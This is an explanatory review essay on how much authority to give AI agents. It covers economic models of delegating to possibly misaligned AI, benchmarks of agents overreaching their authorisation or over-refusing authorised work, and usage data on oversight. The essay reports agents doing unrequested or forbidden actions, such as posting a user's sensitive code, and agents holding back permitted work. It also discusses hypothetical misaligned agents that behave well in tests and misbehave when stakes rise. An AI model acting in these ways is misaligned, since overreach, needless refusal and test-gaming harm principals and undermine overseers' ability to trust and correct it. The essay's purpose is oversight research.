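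The best limit on an AI's information is one-sided. If an action usually does harm, the AI should have any information that could prove a particular case safe, but only limited information about which cases are the most dangerous. For example, an agent clearing out a folder of mostly needed files could see which files another program can regenerate, but nothing that would lead it to the signed contracts. If most of the files were junk, the rule would be reversed. In practice, information is rarely so easy to separate, and the designer has to know in advance how much each piece could reveal. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to work that out from real data.

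They then ask which groups a designer should leave to the AI. When the stakes are equal, the answer depends only on how far the share of patients who benefit is from one half. Their example has three age groups, and solving the model for each gives the cutoffs in the last column.

| Age group | Share the treatment would help | Distance from one half | The AI decides if the weight on the worst case is below |
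|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 1/18 | 90% |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 1/5 | 71% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 2/5 | 56% |

A very cautious designer therefore relies on the AI only where the chance that acting will help is close to even before the AI has any information. Only a tenth of the over-75s would benefit, so no limit on the AI's information can guarantee that more than a tenth of the patients it picks will benefit. In the youngest group, the designer can guarantee up to four ninths.

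In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the designer handles the clear cases with a fixed rule, such as treating nobody over 75. The AI's judgment adds little in those cases, and relying on it gives a misaligned AI a chance to act against the designer's interests. Similarly, if every draft in a folder is out of date, a team head can set the folder to empty automatically instead of having an agent choose what to delete. This differs from how people usually delegate, which is to let an assistant handle the clear cases and keep the close ones for themselves.

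Whether the case for acting is "even" depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, acting breaks even when about 95% of actions are right. Tuesday's deletion, with a benefit of €50 and a possible loss of €1,000, is almost exactly at that point.

### How far advice should move a decision

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models a person who makes the final decision after hearing a report from an AI, and who may also have information of their own. With a known probability, the AI is aligned and reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it is misaligned and can report anything. The person looks for the decision rule with the highest payoff, assuming that a misaligned AI would report whatever does the most damage.

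The best rule is to take moderate reports at face value and replace extreme ones with the nearest report that is still acceptable. Dworczak and Smolin call the acceptable reports the *trust region*. In their example, a doctor decides whether to send a patient for more tests, and an AI reports the chance that the patient is ill. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious and every level of belief is equally likely, their formula gives these regions:

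| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports that the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI is 90% likely to be aligned and reports a 97% chance of illness, the doctor acts as if it had reported 76%, and combines that with the interview and examination. A misaligned AI does the most damage by making the doctor adopt the most extreme belief it can, so limiting how extreme that belief can be limits the damage. The doctor doesn't need to discount a report of 60%, because a misaligned AI would gain more from a more extreme report.

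The 50% threshold applies to questions with two possible answers. Suppose instead that exactly one of three venues is suitable, and an aligned AI always knows which. If the AI is 40% likely to be aligned, its recommendation is right at least 40% of the time, while a guess is right a third of the time. A misaligned AI has to split its false recommendations between two venues, so they can't fully offset the truthful ones. Dworczak and Smolin show that advice from an AI that is probably misaligned can still be useful if there are enough possible answers and enough different actions to match them.

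If the person has no information of their own and can only say yes or no, the best rule is usually to follow all of the advice or none of it. Let $G$ be the average gain from the cases in which acting is right, and $H$ the average loss from those in which it is wrong. The person should follow the AI only if the chance that it is aligned is above

$$\frac{\max(G,H)}{G+H}.$$

For Tuesday's deletion, $G$ is 47.5 and $H$ is 50, so advice from an AI that knew which deletions were right would be worth following if the AI were more than 51% likely to be aligned. For Monday's deletion, a timely report cuts $H$ to 5, and the threshold rises to 90%. The team head would do well on Monday by deleting every such entry, so the AI could improve the result only slightly but could make it much worse. Fudenberg and Liang reached the same conclusion, although their designer limits in advance what the AI may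 do, while the team head decides afterwards how far to believe it.

A person who receives advice from an AI also shouldn't tell it what they know, because a misaligned AI could use the information to choose a more damaging lie. An aligned AI doesn't need it, since the person can combine it with the AI's report afterwards. Withholding information is harder when the agent works in the person's own inbox, where it can read some of what they know.

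Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an AI could control decisions within an approved operating range, and that any more aggressive recommendation should either be cut back to the nearest permitted action or go to a person for further tests or approval. The spending cap in the workshop example worked the same way. Besides guarding against an agent that always wanted to spend €1,000 too much, a cap limits the damage from an agent whose aims nobody knows.

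One objection to both papers is that they assume a misaligned agent wants to harm its principal. Such an agent is more likely to want something slightly different from what its principal wants, such as good ratings. If so, most of its work will still be useful, and a principal who prepares for the worst will discard much of it. Even with a 99% chance that the agent is aligned, the doctor treats an honest report of 99% as if it were 92%.

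Dworczak and Smolin reply that they assume the worst because the person can't rule out any particular output from a misaligned AI, not because they expect it to be malicious. They also prove that, at least when the number of possible signals is finite, a person who is this cautious with a truly hostile adviser does as well as if they had known its strategy from the start.

That reply is good for a one-off, high-stakes decision. It is less convincing for a calendar agent that a team head has watched for six months, because that evidence rules out some behaviour. A principal may also know an upper limit on the agent's bias, which is all that the spending rule from He and colleagues requires. Fudenberg and Liang list partial alignment as an open problem.

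In the two-type example, the team head's pessimism about the agent's choices has a fairly small effect on the threshold for asking. If the misaligned agent were wrong every time instead of half the time, the threshold would fall only from 3.5% to 1.8%, whereas lowering the catch rate from 40% to 5% raised it to 32%. An agent that was always wrong would also reveal its misalignment within a week.

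### Many copies of one agent

A dishonest human assistant harms one team. If a thousand teams use the same model, they may all have the same problem at once.

Suppose the chance of misalignment is 3%, just low enough for each team to let its agent act on Monday. Each deletion is then worth €27 on average. If a thousand teams used unrelated assistants, about 30 would be misaligned, and the teams would almost certainly gain about €27,000 in total. If they all used copies of one agent, they would have a 97% chance of gaining €42,500 and a 3% chance of losing €475,000. The average is the same, but a developer or insurer responsible for all thousand teams might reasonably want the agents to ask even when the doubt is low enough that each team, considering only itself, would let its agent act.

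Copies also make a fault easier to find. Suppose 20 of the teams check one deletion each by opening the calendar, and catch 80% of the wrong ones. They should find about one wrong deletion if the model is aligned and about eight if it isn't. At €10 a question, this costs €200, and the results are evidence about all thousand teams' agents. A question that isn't worthwhile for one team can therefore be worthwhile for all of them together, if they share what they find and the other 980 agents haven't already acted.

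The checks have to be independent of the agent, though, because an automated reviewer built on the same model may share the agent's fault and approve its worst actions. The teams would then be in the bottom row of the table of catch rates.

### What a good record shows

A principal who doubts an agent can start it on small tasks and check the results. In the two-type example, suppose the team head initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is misaligned, and checks each deletion independently and perfectly. An aligned agent gets a deletion right 95% of the time and a misaligned one 50%, so each correct deletion multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. After two correct deletions, the chance of misalignment is 3%, which is already low enough to let the agent act on Monday. After ten, it is about 0.02%.

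This works quickly because the misaligned agent is careless even when someone is checking. But a misaligned agent might behave well on small tasks and wait. Suppose the initial 10% chance of misalignment is split evenly between a careless agent and a patient one, and that a patient agent does small tasks as well as an aligned one. A long run of correct deletions all but rules out the careless agent, but it slightly raises the chance of a patient one, from 5% to about 5.3%. The chance then stays there, so the team head learns nothing more from successes after the twentieth.

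The same problem affects formal testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that can partly tell tests from real use. If real use sometimes includes a sign that never appears in tests, the AI can behave well until it sees that sign, and running more tests will not make catching it more likely. For an agent that has only ever tidied calendars, being asked to pay a €50,000 invoice could be such a sign.

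Larger tasks also require stronger evidence of alignment. Suppose a wrong action would lose €10,000 instead of €1,000, and an aligned agent is a tenth as likely to make a mistake. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of misalignment above which the agent should ask first falls from 3.5% to 0.35%. A record that leaves a 1% chance of misalignment is then good enough for the small task but not for the large one, even if the agent would behave the same way on both.

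Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, offers a policy for adjusting an AI's authority as evidence comes in. It suits decisions that an organisation can split, such as how much of a portfolio to hold in shares. The organisation follows the AI with weight $w$ and an independently checked method with weight $1-w$. If the AI recommends 80%, the other method recommends 40% and $w$ is a quarter, the organisation holds 50%. The policy updates its beliefs about market conditions by Bayes' rule and then chooses $w$, taking into account the AI's past reliability and a measure of risk,

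$$\text{risk} = H(1+D)C,$$

where $H$ is how uncertain the organisation is about current conditions, $D$ is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and $C$ is the expected loss under those beliefs. If $C$ is ten times as high, so is the measured risk, and the AI gets less authority unless the expected benefit has grown too. Success on small tasks therefore doesn't automatically carry over to large ones.

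Stated confidence alone doesn't raise the AI's authority. When Dixon replayed historical market data and changed only the AI's reported confidence, its authority, $w$, stayed at 0.76. When Dixon improved the AI's evidence and kept its reported confidence the same, $w$ rose from 0.26 to 0.76. An agent would gain no authority under this policy by describing its own requests as safe.

In simulations of an AI that stopped being reliable, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged 35% when the organisation followed the AI alone and 12.5% under the policy. When the AI was excellent, the portfolio grew more slowly under the policy, at 6.1% a year instead of 8.9%. Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones. The policy performed best when the AI's quality was high, improving or unstable. When the AI was consistently poor, a simple rule that kept close to the checked method did slightly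 better.

These comparisons use a score that penalises giving the AI authority when risk is high, which is close to what the policy is designed to maximise. In the historical replay, the policy gave the AI more authority as its evidence improved, as Dixon intended, but the portfolio's return for the risk it took fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

A more basic limit is that Dixon's policy is designed to infer the hidden state of the market, not the AI's motives. The policy can reduce the authority of an AI whose forecasts are getting worse, but an AI that forecasts well until the stakes are high enough would gain authority up to that point.

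An agent can end up with a misleading record without planning to, because it can build a reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. They suggest capping the value of what an agent with little trust may handle. A cap limits the loss from an agent that behaves well while it waits for a chance to misbehave, even if nobody detects it. But each time the principal raises the cap, the old record is a weaker guide to how the agent will behave under the new one. Herrmann and colleagues simulated principals learning from experience when to delegate. They warn that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise, because one of the errors may be the disaster the principal wanted to avoid.

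A principal can sometimes test how an agent would behave on a large task without risking real damage. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen to give an AI tasks without revealing which are real. If the AI can't remember earlier tasks and the principal runs enough tests, a misaligned AI will either misbehave in a test or behave well on every task to avoid being caught. A team head could give the agent a copy of the finance system and see whether it pays a false €50,000 invoice. The less convincing the copy, the less the result would show. An agent that reads the company's email might recognise the test because no email mentions the supplier.

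## Written rules and the judgment of current models

An agent tidying the team's calendar relies on what its developer taught it about when to ask, any rules from the team head, and its own judgment. It can't look up how likely a deletion is to be wrong or how much would be lost if it were.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says that Claude should look for ways to avoid delays from waiting for a person during long tasks. Claude can send somebody a question and keep working, or make a choice that is clear and easy to reverse. It should take special care before a destructive action, when pausing is most likely to be worth the delay. It should also stay within what its principals have asked and authorised it to do.

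OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) separates misunderstanding a task from carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's aims, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To limit the harm from bad execution, it should control side effects, express uncertainty, stay within bounds and keep the user informed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself.

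Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's report, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Most of these rules correspond to terms in the first section's inequality.

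| Rule | Developer | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if the action depends on a guess about what the user wants | OpenAI | Chance of error, $q$ |
| Stay within what the principal authorised | Anthropic, OpenAI | Chance of error, $q$, since overreach counts as an error |
| Control side effects | OpenAI | Loss, $L$ |
| Take special care before destructive actions | Anthropic | Loss, $L$, and recovery share, $s$ |
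| Make choices clear and reversible | Anthropic | Recovery share, $s$ |
| Avoid the delay of waiting for a person | Anthropic | Attention cost, $c$ |
| Fail the task rather than work around the rules | Microsoft | None, since no benefit $B$ is large enough to justify it |

The table does not include the catch rate, $d$. A model that followed Anthropic's rule would pause before Tuesday's deletion even if the team head approved everything unread, when leaving the entry alone would be better. None of the rules gives a figure either, so the model has to decide what counts as destructive and when a question is appropriate. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution.

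### Judging a proposed action

The calendar edit and the deleted thumbnail in the first section come from Pochampally's DelegationBench, which tests how well models judge such cases. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature. Most of the others test whether other influences, such as alarming words, affect the model's judgment. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged every scenario five times.

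Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently. At least two chose the same response in 149 cases, including 69 where the majority chose acting and 71 where it chose asking permission. All three agreed in only 79. The models matched the majority in 51% to 73% of cases.

To test how informative such a score is, Pochampally wrote a crude rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. Otherwise, it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. It agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the changed feature in 22 to 34. A model can therefore score well without responding to the differences between cases.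 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

| Change within the pair | Change in how often a model chose to act, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user didn't request the action | −78 to −100 |
| The action can't be undone | −17 to −63 |
| A mistake would be more costly | 0 to −65 |
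| Other people will see the result | +2 to −17 |

The weak response in the last row matters for the team calendar, where a wrong deletion sends notices to eight people. But each row is based on only three families of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also change something else. When those pairs are excluded, raising the stakes made Claude Opus 4.8 act 100 points less often and GPT-5.6 Sol only 12 points less often.

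The models were stricter than the students about actions that nobody had requested. The students' votes for acting fell from 81% to 53% when the user asked for something narrower, but in 8 of the 12 pairs most of them would still have acted. Three technically trained students can't represent users in general, but their leniency suggests that people differ over how much an instruction permits. The models were more lenient than the students in one boundary case about managing a calendar, where they chose to act in 94% of trials and most of the students would have asked.

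The wording of the test also affected the results. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to the models in five formats that should be equivalent. Changing the format moved Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting by at most 4 percentage points, but it moved the rate for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by more than 52.

### Judging and acting

In these tests, the model only had to judge one proposed action. Pochampally then gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and up to three turns. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but they could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. The table shows five of the models.

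| Model | Asked permission when judging | Ended by asking when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The model that agreed most with the students hardly ever asked when it had a task to do. Pochampally can't tell which difference between the two tests caused the drop. In the second test, the model had to construct the action itself and answer in a different form, and the instructions never mentioned permission. The last difference could matter a lot, because an agent looking for a way to finish a task may never consider whether it has permission. If so, it would help to ask separately for a judgment on each action, as an automated reviewer does.

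A team head who chose an agent by its answers to "Would you delete this?" could be badly misled. The judgments were still somewhat informative, because each model, when working, took the proposed action more often in the scenarios where its judgments more strongly favored acting.

### Overreach on ordinary requests

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its principal hadn't authorised. Each task lists the actions that would be overreach. The test software allows these actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix.

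The study tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Agents overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate varied from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort and in the same framework. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Agents that finished the task had overreached about as often as agents in general, so a principal can't infer from a good result that the agent stayed within its instructions.

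Whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm didn't have much effect either. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also overreached more under ordinary pressure, from sources such as messages or files in the workspace (23.5%), than when an attacker had planted instructions for them to find (17.6%). Developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions, which may explain the lower figure.

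Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The simulated user was supposed to refuse any forbidden action, so the agents that consulted it and still overreached must mostly have asked about something else or gone ahead despite a refusal. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. It doesn't prove that asking prevented overreach, since an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways.

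The 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday work. The tasks come from situations in which agents are known to have gone wrong, which probably raises the rate, and the test doesn't count overreach that isn't on a task's list, which lowers it. Some principals might not object to every listed action, just as Pochampally's students accepted most of the unrequested actions they saw.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an instruction is unclear. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 software tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, and 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differ in how clearly the user states the action and identifies its target, and in whether a mistake would affect a shared live system. The agents worked without approval prompts, and all used older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

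When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often did nothing. The agents did worst when the target was unclear. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of their actions were correct and limited to what was necessary, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

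Agents acted about as often when the same task was on a shared live system. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% where it would spread, and they did not ask more often when it would spread. They did ask more often as the target became less clear, which Ji and colleagues attribute to a missing target giving the agent something definite to ask about. The agents asked information questions, but a larger possible loss seldom led them to ask permission questions.

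Stating the limits of a task can help an agent stay within them. In *OverEager-Bench*, the benchmark in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user might ask an agent to tidy a messy folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would leave the backup alone. In 76 of the scenarios, the researchers compared a prompt that spelled out what the user had agreed to with an otherwise identical one that left this out. The table gives the share of Claude Code runs in which the agent overreached.

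| Model running in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

The researchers selected these scenarios by hand. In a larger set of 500, where they also randomly varied the wording, files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. A clear statement of limits seems to help a lot in some situations but very little in most.

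The agent framework had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as asking before it continues. This restraint didn't seem to stop it from finishing tasks, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. But in AuthorizationBench, OpenHands did about as badly as the other two frameworks, with rates between 18.1% and 19.7% for all three. Its advantage may have disappeared because Zhang and colleagues gave every agent a way to reach the user, or it may depend on the kind of task.

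A person rechecked a sample of 50 runs that Qu and colleagues had scored automatically, and found that about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all in one type of scenario. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.5% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios were built to bring out overreach, so the close match with AuthorizationBench's 19.2% doesn't make either figure a better guide to ordinary use.

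### Holding back authorised work

Other tests find almost the opposite. In *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), models judge whether a workplace agent should go ahead or wait for a person. The test has 106 scenarios, many based on public incidents, and was run on 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, using models released by early June 2026. The models held back 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0% of those that should have waited.

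For 13 scenarios, the researchers kept the outline of a well-known incident but reversed the evidence. In one original, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the notices. In the reversed version, the agent has a single notice to send, and signed checks confirm the debt, the legal authority and a fair process. Only 6 of the 30 let it go ahead. Overall, the models were right on 98.5% of the original incidents and 63.8% of the reversed ones.

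The size of this gap depends heavily on who decides the right answer. Three independent raters also labelled the scenarios, and under their majority labels the gap shrinks to about 4 points, though the models still wrongly hold 41.1% of the actions that should go ahead. In 17 scenarios, the test software had added a risk warning because of words such as "score" in the evidence, and leaving out those scenarios lowers the original 28.1% to 19.4%. The scenarios in which the agent should act may also be harder.

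The models' instructions may also explain some of the caution. The instructions were to ask only when an action was materially risky, and they listed external, sensitive and costly actions as examples. A debt notice is both external and sensitive, so holding it was a reasonable way to follow them, even with signed checks attached.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) also finds too much caution, this time in agents that carry out tasks instead of judging them. It starts with harmful tasks and uses four versions of each, with the same tools and much the same steps. The two most informative versions are a task that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but isn't authorised.

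| Model | Completed tasks that looked risky but were authorised | Blocked harm in tasks that looked routine but weren't authorised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The last two rows suggest that lack of ability isn't the main problem. The uncensored version of the same small model completed more than twice as many authorised tasks, but it also let through far more of the harmful ones.

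### How one agent can make both mistakes

The overreach studies alone suggest that agents should ask more, while *SteerBench-Work* and *AgentBoundary* alone suggest that they should ask less. The studies mostly used different models, but that doesn't explain the disagreement, because some models in DelegationBench often overreached and also often held back unnecessarily. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where most of the students would have stopped, and held back in 19.4% of those where most of them would have acted. Making it more cautious about everything would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second.

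A better explanation is that the tests use different kinds of unauthorised action. *AgentBoundary* takes them from harmful tasks, many of them cybercrime, with the intention disguised. Models have a lot of training in spotting misuse, and they block it almost every time. They treat authorised tasks that resemble misuse the same way. In the overreach studies, the user is honest and the agent does more than it was asked to, such as replying on a forum or deleting an extra file, and nothing about these actions suggests a crime.

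Models react to serious consequences as well as to alarming words. Pochampally tested this with small groups of scenarios that combined harmless or risky-sounding wording with trivial or serious consequences. On average, the wording changed how often the models acted by no more than 10 percentage points. Serious consequences had at least as large an effect in every group, and in the group about changing code they made models act 94 points less often. Models may become too cautious when a whole situation resembles a familiar disaster, as in the reversed incidents.

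The difference between judging and acting also explains part of the disagreement. *SteerBench-Work* asks models directly whether an action should go ahead, and DelegationBench's models were more cautious when judging in this way than when acting. This difference can't explain the results of *AgentBoundary*, whose agents did the work themselves.

More reasoning isn't a reliable remedy. In *SteerBench-Work*, going from minimal to high reasoning roughly doubled the share of authorised actions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly held, from 14.3% to 30.4%. The same change helped the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, whose share fell from 80.4% to 44.6%. What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. Yang and colleagues, who built *AgentBoundary*, trained a small additional model that revises an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has found out so far.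 Across ten combinations of model and framework, this raised completion of risky-looking authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 points and blocking of disguised harm by an average of 5.4. An agent can therefore reduce both mistakes at once by paying more attention to the evidence.

### When a rule should replace the agent's judgment

Models are much better at choosing whether to act or ask when a written policy settles the question. Pochampally gave three models such policies, and they were right 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case. One of them was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had asked in only 4.2% of its tasks without a rule. The three models made six errors in total, all of them unnecessary questions. They also chose correctly at all 17 decision points from a simulated shop, where they had to use tools. These cases were short and had clear facts, so the results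 show what models can do with a good rule, but not how often they would follow one over a long stretch of work.

Even a rule that the agent always follows can be worse than its judgment, because the rule treats different cases alike. Suppose the agent regularly finds calendar entries to delete. Some are like Monday's, where a question wastes €6.95. Others are like Tuesday's, where deleting the entry without a question loses €29.05 compared with asking. Let $r$ be the share that are like Tuesday's. Compared with an agent that always chose correctly between asking and acting, the average loss per deletion is then

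$$\text{always ask: } 6.95(1-r), \qquad \text{always act: } 29.05\,r.$$

An agent that uses its own judgment makes some of each mistake. In DelegationBench, Claude Sonnet 5 acted in 36.5% of the cases where the students would have stopped, and held back in 20% of those where they would have acted. If it made the same mistakes with the calendar, and asked whenever it held back, its average loss would be

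$$0.365 \times 29.05\,r + 0.20 \times 6.95(1-r).$$

Comparing the three gives the best arrangement for each share of risky cases.

| Possible loss from a wrong deletion in the risky cases | Always act | Use the agent's judgment | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | Below 7% | 7% to 34% | Above 34% |
| €10,000 | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 3.8% | Above 3.8% |

The agent's judgment is worth using only when the deletions are a mixture of harmless and risky ones. If nearly all are harmless, its unnecessary questions do more damage than its other questions prevent. If many are risky, or a few are very risky, the team head should have it ask every time. The range in which judgment is best also narrows if the agent asks less often when acting than when only judging what to do. If both kinds of question became rarer in the same proportion as Sonnet 5's did in Pochampally's tests, the 34% in the first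 row would fall to about 26%.

These thresholds are based on a team head who catches 80% of errors and an agent whose judgment was measured using three students' opinions. A team could substitute its own figures for both by labelling a few dozen past decisions. Labelling would also show whether the team's members agree about what the agent may do. If they don't, improving the agent's judgment can't settle the matter, and somebody has to choose a rule.

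A rule is less likely to be too blunt if it divides cases by a fact the agent can check. "Be careful with destructive actions" leaves the agent to judge what is destructive. "Ask before you delete an entry for a meeting that starts within 24 hours" gives it a time to check. If the meeting is on Tuesday afternoon, the agent has to ask before deleting the entry on Tuesday morning, but not on Monday morning.

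Rules can permit an agent to act as well as require it to ask. An agent that keeps holding approved payments might do better with a rule that a signature from the finance department is enough for any payment under €2,000. The models in *SteerBench-Work* were given plenty of signed evidence, but their instructions didn't establish that a signature was enough to act on.

A rule can't prevent a mistake if the agent is wrong about a fact the rule depends on. If an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and deletes it, it breaks a rule against deleting live data while believing it has complied. Ji and colleagues found that when the target was unclear, agents usually picked the wrong one, so a rule for destructive actions should require the agent to name the exact target when it asks for permission. The person answering can then notice a wrong name, which they couldn't do if the agent only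 asked whether it could delete "the old database".

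## What deployed agents and their users do

People who use an agent every day often stop approving each step and instead let it work, interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this change in millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

The data came from Claude Code and from agents that other companies build on Claude. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all of them concerned software. The other companies' agents do more varied work, but the researchers could see only single actions, not how they fitted together. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

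### From approving to watching

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

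These two increases are consistent. A user who is asked to approve each command can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Once the user stops approving commands individually, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent partway through a task.

Watching an agent limits how far a repeated mistake spreads, but it does very little about a single action that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting forty calendar entries one by one, and the team head notices after the second. Interrupting the agent saves the other 38. But if the only mistake is deleting Tuesday's budget review, the cancellation notices will have gone to eight people before the team head can react.

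Users often interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came when users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude in only about 3% of turns.

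### The questions Claude chose to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The table lists its most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
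| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last row consists clearly of permission questions. Most of the others ask for something without which the agent can't easily continue.

Anthropic takes the extra questions on hard tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily. The number of questions doesn't show whether Claude asks at the right moments, because an agent could ask twice as many questions about which software library to use and still delete a database without asking.

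### Rare actions that nobody can undo

The researchers sampled 998,481 actions taken by agents that other companies had built, and had Claude score each action's risk from 1 to 10. Most scored low. Sending meeting reminders automatically, which resembles the team calendar example, averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Showing patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk. Several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests rather than real work.

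About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex.

Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. But an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask eight questions per thousand actions, few enough that a person would have time to read each one.

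The 0.8% figure depends on Claude's judgment of what is reversible. Deleting a calendar entry looks reversible if one forgets that it also sends cancellation notices. An agent that overlooks such an effect won't ask about it, and a classifier built on the same model may not count the action as irreversible.

### Why usage data can't show that watching is safe

Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, and advises governments not to require a person to approve every action. The later test, in which people who approved commands let most of the dangerous ones through, gives this advice some support. But it doesn't show that people catch more dangerous commands when they watch an agent instead of approving each command.

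An interruption rate includes only the mistakes people notice. Suppose a newcomer's agent goes wrong in 6 turns out of 100 and the newcomer interrupts 5 of them. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so the agent goes wrong in 15 turns out of 100, and the user interrupts 9. These rates match Anthropic's figures, yet the experienced user misses six mistakes and the newcomer misses one. If the experienced user's agent had gone wrong in only 10 turns, the rates would still match those figures, but both users would have missed one mistake.

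Experienced users also differ from newcomers in other ways. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Users whose agents destroyed a week's work may well have quit long before reaching that number. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people finding the setting they wanted.

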